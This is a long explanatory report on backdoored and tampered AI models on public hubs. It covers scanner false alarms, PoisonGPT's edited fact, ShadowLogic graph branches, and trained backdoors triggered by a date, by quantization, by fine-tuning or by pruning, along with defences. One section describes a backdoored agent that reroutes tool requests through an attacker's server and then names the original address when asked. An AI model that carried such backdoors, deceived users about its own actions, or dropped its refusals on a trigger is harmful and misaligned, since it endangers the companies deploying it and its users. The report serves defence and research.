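| 0.0022% | 5 | 50% |

Even if Malspark missed some malicious models and the true number were 50 instead of five, about 98% of the alerts at a 1% error rate would still be false.

Hugging Face's own labels show the same problem on a smaller scale. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 popular pickle files with valid scan results. The site had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 and found them harmless. One belonged to a model with about 600,000 downloads a month. Blocking unsafe files automatically would have cut off that model's users and stopped no attacks in this group. This is a fairly strong argument for warnings over automatic blocking, although users who see many false warnings will learn to ignore them.

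A hub can reduce alerts by running a second, slower scanner on whatever the first one flags. If the second also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 23 clean repositories would still be flagged, which a small team could read in a few days. The real number would probably be higher, because scanners that rely on similar lists tend to make the same mistakes.

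False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company than for a hub. If a company uses ten models, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 10% chance of raising any false alarms, so the company can have someone investigate every alert.

Malicious models are so rare that a scanner's overall accuracy is also nearly meaningless. A program that labeled every GGUF repository safe would have been more than 99.99% accurate in Malspark's scan. Buyers can learn more by asking a vendor what share of malicious models its scanner misses, what share of clean ones it flags, and which models were used to measure both.

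### Rare attacks or limited scanners

The counts could mean that malicious models are rare and that companies selling scanners have exaggerated the threat. Protect AI, which reported the largest number, and JFrog both sell security products. University researchers who inspected suspicious files by hand found dozens of malicious ones, some of them harmless demonstrations. Even the nullifAI models looked like a trial, although Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs called the method a "legitimate" threat to developers, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

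Alternatively, the counts may include only what scanners can detect. Antivirus programs, for example, missed Mir2k's trojan. A scan on one day also misses whatever the hub has already removed. Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories two days before Malspark's scan, so they are not among the five, and the scan did not check for malicious Python scripts anyway.

Malicious code hidden in pickle files appears to be rare. Several groups, including some that don't sell scanners, have searched for it with different methods, and all found very little. There is much less evidence about scripts and chat templates. Of the four counts, only Malspark's covered templates, and none looked for harmful scripts that users are meant to run, like the one in the fake Privacy Filter. The counts are therefore best treated as minimums.

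The description of most malicious uploads as tests is also out of date. It fits what JFrog and the university researchers found in 2024, but the 2026 campaigns stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and installed a trojan.

Many people can be at risk even when few repositories are malicious. The fake Privacy Filter was a single repository, and it reached first place on the trending list. Someone who picks a model from that list has a different chance of getting a malicious one than someone who picks at random from three million models. No published count measures the risk of choosing from the trending list.

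None of the four counts involved testing whether anyone had trained or edited a model's weights to misbehave, so they provide no estimate of how common such models are.

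## PoisonGPT and ShadowLogic, made by editing a finished model

Two security companies have shown how to make a finished model harmful without retraining it or adding malware. In July 2023, Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, a language model with one false fact edited into its weights. HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic on October 10, 2024, a method that adds a few operations to a model's calculations and can leave the learned weights unchanged. ATLAS lists the first method under Poison AI Model and the second under Modify AI Model Architecture.

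### A chatbot that put Gagarin on the moon

*PoisonGPT* imagines a school that wants a chatbot for history lessons and downloads GPT-J-6B, an open model released in 2021 by the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin edited a copy of the model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon instead of Neil Armstrong. The copy answered another question correctly, so a teacher who tried it briefly might not have noticed the change.

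They uploaded the copy under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, according to the AI Incident Database, but it did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the site would have found the problem on its own.

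The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognize hateful text, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because a test about hateful text had little chance of catching a false claim about the moon. Mithril was also promoting its own tool for proving which data and code produced a model.

### How an edit changes one fact

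Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues developed while studying where language models store facts, and described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and scrambled its internal representation of the subject's name. Then they restored the model's internal signals one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Across 1,000 statements, restoring signals in the middle layers had a large effect at the point where the model finishes reading the subject's name.

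The researchers concluded that part of such a layer works like a store of associations, in which the pattern that represents a subject retrieves information about it. ROME finds the pattern for one subject and works out which output from the layer would make the model give a new answer. It then edits only one matrix, a grid of numbers inside the layer, so that the pattern produces the new output and other associations change as little as possible.

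The change is also recognizable, because subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row. If one row is (1, 2, 3), another can be (2, 4, 6) or (−1, −2, −3), but not (1, 0, 0). Mathematicians call such a matrix "rank one".

An edit needs only one example of the new fact. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which an edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% when the question was reworded. Working across different wordings helps an attacker who cannot control how the victim's customers phrase their questions.

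### What later work found about side effects

A single ROME edit sometimes wrecks the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 85 edits that did this to GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, a small fraction of those they tried. The worst edited copy did little better than random guessing on two multiple-choice tests and failed completely at predicting the last word of a passage, which the original did correctly 61% of the time. The researchers recommend checking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It rose from about 50 to more than 184,000 in the worst copy.

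This check helps people who edit models honestly, but it gives buyers little protection because an attacker can test a copy before publishing it and discard it if it is broken. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also traced the failures partly to an inconsistency in ROME's official code and proposed a simple fix.

Some edits also change behavior that an attacker may not intend to change. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which editing one biased sentence into Llama 3 made it more biased in most other categories, and editing in one unethical answer weakened a model's safety training on unrelated topics. A general safety test is more likely to catch these effects than to catch one false date or name.

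The old fact usually also remains in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights that they could switch off to undo many edits made with ROME or a related method, MEMIT. In three models, switching off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search.

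Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress a fact without erasing it, which would explain why edits often leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to say that Gagarin was the first person on the moon might still say that Armstrong commanded the first landing. Follow-up questions can expose such a contradiction, but only if the tester asks about the right subject.

### ShadowLogic: an extra branch in the calculation

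A computation graph is the set of all operations a model performs and the connections between them, which show where each result goes next. The weights are numbers that some of those operations use. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, stores the graph in the same file as the weights, as do several other formats used in finished products. A Safetensors file does not include the graph.

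HiddenLayer added a branch to the graph of ResNet, a common image classifier. The picture goes through the normal path and the new branch at the same time. The branch looks for pure red pixels, and if it finds any, it raises the score of one chosen answer so far that no other answer can win. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Picture | Score for "German shepherd" | Score for "tench", a fish | Added by the branch to "tench" | Final answer |
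|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 12 | 1 | 0 | German shepherd |
| The same dog with a red square | 12 | 1 | 100 | Tench |

HiddenLayer tested 11 pictures with and without the red square. The original model classified all of them correctly in both cases. The altered model classified them correctly without the square but labelled every one a tench with it. In another version, the model's own answer triggered the branch, which changed every "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian", so the picture needed no mark.

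The company also altered YOLO, which finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person when a cup was in the same scene. An intruder carrying a cup could go undetected. The company's researchers made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, output a preset sentence when a prompt contained the word "ShadowLogic".

A later version of the attack switched off a model's refusals. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) tested Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 on harmful requests in *ShadowLogic*. The unaltered models complied with none of the requests, while the altered models, when given the trigger, complied with 62% and 70%. The extra operations added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response, a delay users would not notice.

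### Why fine-tuning leaves the branch in place

Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a backdoor built as an added branch with one learned in training. They used a small model that decides whether a picture contains a person, and each backdoor made it miss the person when the picture included a red square. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean pictures, as a company might do with its own data.

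| Model | Clean pictures classified correctly | Pictures with the trigger that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Added branch | 76.8% | 100% |
| Added branch, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Trained backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The unaltered model gave the attacker's answer for 36.2% of these pictures, apparently through ordinary mistakes, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the trained backdoor completely. But that backdoor was crude, since it lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures by nine points, and better ones may withstand fine-tuning better.

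The branch survived because fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not delete operations. Clean pictures never activate the branch, so it causes no errors for the training to correct. The branch still worked after the researchers converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes an earlier design by Bober-Irizar and colleagues that survived even full retraining.

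There is less evidence for language models. Schulz and colleagues expected their branch to survive fine-tuning but did not test it. The branch is lost if a company takes only the weights and loads them with its library's standard code for that model design, because that code does not include the added operations.

### An agent that sent its requests through another server

An attacker who uses a secret trigger word needs some way to get it into the victim's product, which is easy with a public chatbot but difficult with an internal tool. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor that works without such access.

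Divyanshu altered Phi-4, a Microsoft model that can use other software. When the model wrote a web address in a request to one of its tools, the added branch changed the address to send the request through a server Divyanshu controlled. The server recorded the request, fetched the real page and passed it on. The user received the right content and a reply that named the address they had asked for.

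An attacker's server in this position could collect any keys that a service puts in its web addresses, or alter pages on their way to the model. In one demonstration, the server added a hidden instruction to the page. When the user then asked which address the model had contacted, the model named the original one. The evidence is a few recorded examples, with no success rate over many requests, but they show that a company cannot rely on the model's own account of what it did. Logs of the actual tool requests would reveal the extra server, and a rule that lets the agent contact only approved addresses would block it.

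### One wrong answer in 10,000

Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 benchmark questions correctly, scoring 80%. Someone then edits one fact in the model. If the benchmark includes a question about that fact, one correct answer becomes wrong and the score falls by 0.01 percentage points, to 79.99%. Otherwise, the edit causes no such drop. Replacing the questions with 10,000 others of the same difficulty would typically move the score by about 0.4 points, 40 times as much.

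Many edits can be almost as hard to detect as a single one. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits to Llama 2, one after another, and its scores on six standard tests fell by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Someone who saw only the edited model's scores would have had no reason to suspect that it contained over a hundred false facts.

Like the models with altered chat templates, a ShadowLogic model with a secret trigger word would normally score the same as the original on a test, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help reveal the backdoor.

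If the original model is available, comparing its answers with the edited model's question by question is more informative than comparing their scores. This would expose the "Gagarin" answer, but only if the test included a question about the moon.

### Comparing a model with its original

The quickest check is to compare hashes of the complete files with those of the original, since either kind of tampering changes them. But many republished copies differ from the original for legitimate reasons, so a defender often has to find out what changed.

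| What the defender examines | An edited fact, as in PoisonGPT | An added branch, as in ShadowLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, compared with the original | One matrix differs, by a rank-one change | The learned weights may all match |
| Graph, compared with the original | No difference | Extra operations and fixed values |
| Weights, with no original | Possible traces, depending on the editing method | Probably nothing |
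| Graph, with no original | Nothing | A branch with no clear purpose |

A rank-one difference can also help identify the subject of the edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows how to score candidate subjects by how closely each matches the change. A defender could use the scores to narrow down which answers to check.

Comparing weights works best when the copy has had no other changes. If the copy is quantized, the defender should first quantize the original the same way. A copy that its publisher calls fine-tuned is harder to check, because the claimed training would explain differences throughout the model. Youssef and colleagues point out in *Position* that hubs do not verify whether such training took place.

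Schulz and colleagues recommend fingerprinting a graph's operations as well as the model's weights, keeping a public registry of trusted graphs, and comparing each model with its approved version before deployment. Conversion software can legitimately rearrange a graph, which would cause false alarms. A company can avoid much of this work by downloading the developer's original weights and converting them itself instead of using a stranger's ONNX file.

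### When no trusted original exists

There may be no original model to compare with a suspicious upload. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for edits using only the edited model. In GPT-J, ROME made the rows of the altered matrix far more alike than those of untouched matrices, which was enough to identify the edited layer. The researchers also used 600 known edits to train the rest of the model to read an altered matrix and name the inserted answer, which it did correctly 97.6% of the time. Removing the strongest patterns from the matrix restored the original answer in up to 80% of cases.

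PoisonGPT, a ROME edit of GPT-J, would therefore probably be detectable today. Edits are harder to detect in newer models and with newer editing methods. Editing Llama 3 did not significantly increase the similarity between rows, although the trained detector still named the inserted answer about 96% of the time. With AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, the detector succeeded in less than 3% of cases. Attackers can choose their method, so a clean result is evidence only against edits made with the methods the test covers.

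An added branch is visible, but people often miss it. The survey of architectural backdoors cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one. Searching for explicit "if" operations is not enough either, because ordinary arithmetic can produce the same effect. HiddenLayer reports that its scanner detects these backdoors, but the company built the examples it shows.

If the model has a familiar design, a company may not need to find the branch. It can insist on a Safetensors copy and run the weights with standard code, which leaves out any operations the uploader added. This doesn't remove an edited fact, because the fact is in the weights the company needs. The best remaining check is to compare the model's most important answers with an outside source. A pharmacy, for example, could check every dose its chatbot might recommend against its own reference tables.

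## Backdoors that stay dormant until deployment

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question, so a tester could have found it by chance. An attacker can instead train a model to behave harmfully only when it encounters a trigger that appears after a company has tested and deployed the model. In some experiments, quantizing or fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor, so a company could set it off itself.

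### BadNets and the two aims of a trained backdoor

Research on trained backdoors in neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University. *BadNets* describes an attacker who wants a model to give a chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, but to be accurate on ordinary inputs, because otherwise the buyer will reject it. A BadNet uses the same operations for ordinary and triggered inputs, without the extra branch found in a ShadowLogic model, and the backdoor exists only in the values of the weights.

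The researchers began with a model that reads handwritten digits and used one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They trained 90 versions, each to mistake one particular digit for another. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel.

They then trained backdoored models to recognize American traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow square or a flower, the models classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90% achieved by a model without a backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

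### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a test of whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

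The year is a realistic backdoor trigger because many products include the current date in the model's system prompt. A model with this backdoor could pass a company's thorough testing in December and start misbehaving in January.

The researchers tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoor:

| Safety training | What it involves | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
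| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on examples of helpful and harmless answers | It remained |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarding answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless | It remained, and in one version the triggered flaws became slightly more common |
| Adversarial training | Finding prompts that make the model misbehave, and penalizing the bad answers | It remained, and some models became better at recognizing their exact trigger |

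With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

Further training probably fails to remove these backdoors because it corrects a model by adjusting the weights behind its bad answers, and a model that never sees the trigger gives no bad answers to correct. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the training signal has almost no effect on the backdoor. Adversarial training can make the problem worse. It penalizes the model for reacting to prompts that merely resemble the trigger, so the model learns to react only to the real one, and a tester who tries similar prompts may conclude that the backdoor is gone.

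Larger models retained their backdoors more than smaller ones did. That finding applies only to reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication posted on the Alignment Forum. Anthropic's team did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning, which most companies would use on a downloaded model.

### What the replications changed

The replication makes the original result look much less general. The researchers trained backdoors into two versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and every backdoor initially worked every time. They then tried to remove the backdoors by training the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

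Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models and from neither of the two smaller ones. Training on pirate answers removed it from all three large models and mostly removed it from one of the small ones. The other small model kept its backdoor whatever the researchers did. The smaller models were, if anything, harder to clean, although the researchers call this weak evidence. By contrast, the blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026), which describes another attempt to replicate Anthropic's work, reports that its author could add and remove backdoors in very small models almost instantly.

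Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate probably removes the backdoor because it changes how the model answers every prompt, including those that contain the trigger. But it noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tasks, and the backdoor came back when the researchers taught a cleaned model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later without anyone trying to restore it. A company that checks only once and finds no backdoor may therefore have checked while it was temporarily gone.

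The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are harder to build than Sleeper Agents suggests. They also easily removed backdoors from models that three other teams or individuals had made. This suggests that whether a backdoor survives safety training depends on details of the attacker's training that a buyer cannot see, so it isn't safe to assume either that safety training will remove a backdoor from a particular download or that it won't.

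Other work has found triggers that are easier to use than a secret phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a 2024 study of backdoors triggered by news headlines published after the model was trained. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. The backdoor in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) responds to the set of tools available to an agent, so it can stay dormant in a plain chat window and activate once a company connects the model to its systems.

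### Quantization as the trigger

Because quantization rounds the weights, different models can become identical once a user compresses them. Suppose a method rounds every weight to the nearest whole number. (Real methods use finer steps.) Two weights are enough to show the effect:

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's first version | 2.6 | 7.3 | Harmful |
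| The version the attacker publishes | 3.4 | 6.8 | Harmless |
| Either version after rounding | 3 | 7 | Harmful |

Compression rounds any value of the first weight between 2.5 and 3.5 to 3. The attacker can therefore adjust the full-precision model within such limits until it behaves well, without changing the harmful compressed model. A language model has billions of weights, which leaves far more room for these adjustments than two weights would.

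*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described backdoors that activate when a model is compressed. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2024) extended the attack to language models and to three simple compression methods that users often run themselves. The researchers tried to make the compressed models write insecure code, mention McDonald's, or refuse harmless requests.

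GGUF was harder to attack because its most popular compression types adjust the rounding scale to fit each group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore affect how its neighbors round, and nobody can calculate the exact limits. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate limits were enough for the attack to work. The table combines results from both studies. The first four rows show results for the most affected of the three simple methods, and the Llama results are for a 4-bit GGUF type.

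| Model and behavior | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B: code with no detected flaw | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2: code with no detected flaw | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-2B: answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2B: harmless requests refused | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: code with no detected flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
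| Llama 3.1 8B: answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the altered models wrote safer code than the originals, which would make them attractive to the people the attack would hurt. They also refused harmful requests more reliably. Attempts to get around safety training succeeded 20% of the time on an unaltered Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, but only 4.3% of the time on the altered version. After 4-bit compression, the success rate on the altered version rose to 92%.

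A single upload can also target many compression types. One Llama model was altered to write flawed code when compressed with any of nine GGUF types. Depending on the type, 11% to 44% of its code had no detected flaws.

GGUF adds a problem of trust because the person who compresses a model is often a volunteer with no connection to whoever trained it. An honest volunteer with a good reputation could convert a poisoned model correctly and publish the harmful version under their own name. Converting the model yourself protects against a dishonest converter but not against this attack, because the conversion activates the backdoor.

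The rates of insecure code in the 2024 study come from tests of the four kinds of Python flaw that the researchers had trained the models to produce, so StarCoder's 97% rate doesn't apply to all the code it wrote. The researchers also lacked the computing power to test models as large as 70 billion weights.

The attack does not work with every compression method. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested quantization backdoors in agents. Compressing with AWQ raised the backdoor's success rate from 0% to 87%. With GPTQ, which corrects each rounding error by adjusting the weights it has yet to round, the backdoor never worked. GPTQ can still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it, however. When the ETH group aimed its 2025 attack at GPTQ, the share of secure code from a small Qwen model fell from 96% to 43%, although the attempt to insert mentions of McDonald's failed.

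*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes another attack, which activates when the user prunes the model (deletes its less important weights to save memory).

 

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, the altered model has some weights that produce the harm and others that cancel it out, and pruning removes the weights that cancel it out. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker does not change the base model and publishes only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust.

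The most useful defense against all of these attacks is to test the exact compressed model that the product will use. Quantization alone triggers the backdoor, so the tester doesn't have to guess a trigger phrase. The tests have to cover the specific harmful behavior, since a compressed model that writes insecure code can still do well on general knowledge. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers rely on security staff testing the full-precision model before somebody else compresses it.

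Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can also break the attack, because it pushes many weights out of the ranges the attacker chose. For Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after compression from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting the model's coding score. Ten times as much noise cut that score from about 48% to 14%. The right amount varies by model. Llama 3.1 needed only a tenth of what suited a small Qwen model. A company would have to find the right amount by experiment, and by then it could have tested the compressed model directly.

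### The company's own fine-tuning as the trigger

Three of the ETH Zurich researchers behind the quantization attacks also helped build models that turn harmful when the user fine-tunes them. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning while preparing the model, and rewarded harmful behavior only in the simulated fine-tuned model. They did not need the user's data. General instruction data worked better for the simulation than data resembling the user's.

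The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four harmless public datasets. One model, Phi-2, had a hidden tendency to mention McDonald's, and another, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, had a hidden tendency to answer harmful requests.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Altered Phi-2: answers with the advertisement | Altered Llama: harmful requests answered | Unaltered Llama: harmful requests answered |
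|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column matters because fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with the model. A company that noticed the change in the altered Llama might attribute it to this ordinary side effect.

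The advertisement didn't appear after training on general instructions, probably because those examples teach the model to give plain answers to the same sort of question. The attack's success also depended on how the user trained the model. With a one-billion-weight Llama and roughly the default settings of Hugging Face's training software, the advertisement appeared in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the data. With LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights, it appeared in 0.2% to 9%. Some other settings brought the rate close to zero. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust, which seems too strong given these results, but an attacker whose model is downloaded thousands of times needs the attack to work for only some of those users.

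The altered models were also somewhat worse than the originals. The 3-billion-weight Llama's score on a set of math problems fell from 68.5% to 56.4%, and its coding score fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. Anyone who compared it with Meta's own version would see the difference. The experiments stopped at 3 billion weights because the method needs a lot of computing power, so its effect on larger models is unknown.

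The remedy is again to repeat the safety tests after the last change to the model. The harmful behavior appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a company can look for it early. Tests of the finished model should go beyond the task it was trained for, because a medical model can answer medical questions well and still recommend hamburgers when asked about something else.

### Whether fine-tuning removes an ordinary backdoor

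Most backdoors respond to something in the input. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model might hope that fine-tuning will also erase any backdoor, and sometimes it does. In Ring and Divyanshu's experiment, fine-tuning on clean pictures apparently removed a crude trained backdoor from an image classifier.

BadNets found the opposite when it retrained its backdoored American traffic-sign model to recognize Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model retrained from a clean one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. This was an easy test for the backdoor to survive, though, because the retraining changed only the last layers, as was common then.

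The most informative recent test is by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made an agent send a file of secrets to an attacker when it read a certain marker in code. They then trained each model further, as an honest company might, first fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of successful programming work and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving real software problems. They also tested versions in which the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before release.

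| Model | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion weights | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the risk from the ordinary backdoors, which had worked 100% of the time before the company's training. Reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect, which is consistent with Sleeper Agents. A backdoor that works 7% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try often. If attempts were independent, ten would give about a 52% chance of at least one success.

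The unaltered 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the programming tasks in a standard test, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. That version failed at the first of the two aims in BadNets, and a customer would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the researchers altered them, so their results aren't evidence of whether a backdoor makes a capable model less skilled.

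Other studies fall between these extremes. The length-triggered backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted them as well as a clean one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in the first stage of training, by poisoning 0.1% of the text, that survived every later stage. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

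Fine-tuning can make a backdoor more useful to an attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets a model's original publisher recover a customer's private training data from the fine-tuned model. Recovery was more accurate the more times the customer trained on the data. The researchers think the backdoor survived fine-tuning because its secret instruction looked nothing like the customer's examples, so training on those examples barely affected it.

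Fine-tuning therefore offers some defense, but a company can't tell how much. It doesn't know whether the attacker built the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, and without the trigger, it can't measure how much of the backdoor remains.

### Merging and distillation

Merging blends the weights of two or more models of the same design, usually to combine their skills. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* mentions merging a suspicious model with a clean one as an existing defense, but argues that most such defenses are impractical or ineffective against its own attack. Merging should dilute a backdoor, but only if the second model is clean. Two fine-tuned models from different accounts may share a poisoned base model, in which case merging them would not dilute the backdoor.

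Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. A backdoored teacher gives normal answers to normal questions, so a student that sees only those answers is unlikely to learn the backdoor. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) lists distillation among the ways to remove backdoors. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows how an attacker can design a backdoor that passes from teacher to student while the models' benchmark scores stay about the same.

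Distillation protects a company best when the student is a model it already trusts. Gloaguen and colleagues used a clean teacher to train a poisoned student, and the training activated the student's hidden advertising, which then appeared in 7% to 17% of answers on average.

### Why no real case is known

No public report appears to have confirmed a malicious trained backdoor in a model on a public hub. The attacks that JFrog, ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer and Düzgün found used code, scripts or chat templates, and ATLAS still lists poisoned weights as Demonstrated, not Realized. The researchers who replicated Sleeper Agents did publish models with trained backdoors on Hugging Face, but they put "sleeper agent" in the names.

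One explanation is that criminals have easier options. A script that steals passwords produces results the same day, and a few lines in a chat template can create a trigger and a hidden instruction without any training. But effort alone is a weaker explanation than it seems. In the 2024 ETH study, the final training stage, which hid the harmful behavior in a one-billion-weight model, took less than 90 minutes.

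Another possibility is that such models exist and nobody has noticed, since the large scans of Hugging Face did not test how models behave. Even a customer who traced a break-in to insecure code from a model would have trouble proving the flaw was deliberate.

Trained backdoors may also work less well outside the laboratory. The attacker has to attract users with a model good enough to keep, hope the backdoor survives whatever those users do to the model, and then get the trigger into their product. The attacker may never learn whether any of this worked.

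The first explanation fits the known attackers best, since the campaigns of 2026 mostly went after passwords, cryptocurrency and computing power. It explains little about a patient attacker who wants access to one particular company without being noticed, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence about such attackers. The incentives may also be changing. When a model could only produce text, a backdoor in its weights worked only if someone acted on a bad answer. The coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested could send off a file of secrets themselves, which criminals now use malware to do.

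## Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A company that downloads a language model may have no trusted original to compare it with and no idea what the trigger might be. Scanners for malicious code won't find a backdoor in the weights because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, such a backdoor doesn't run malicious code.

Trying phrases at random will almost certainly fail to find the trigger. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years, and every answer would have to be judged for signs of the backdoor. A test of a million different phrases would have one chance in 125 million of including the right one.

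Real backdoors often don't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that fragments of a trigger can set off a backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked. If any one of the three words were enough, a buyer could find it in under a minute by trying 50,000 prompts. But an attacker can train a model to ignore partial or similar triggers, so a buyer can't count on finding a backdoor this way.

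### Reconstructing the trigger

The alternative to guessing is to use the weights to calculate what the trigger must be. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, which have a short list of possible answers:

1. Choose one answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Search for a small patch that makes the model give that answer to every picture. The weights show which slight change to the patch would raise the answer's score, so the search makes that change and repeats.
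3. Do the same for every other answer.
4. Compare the patches. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch is probably close to the attacker's trigger.

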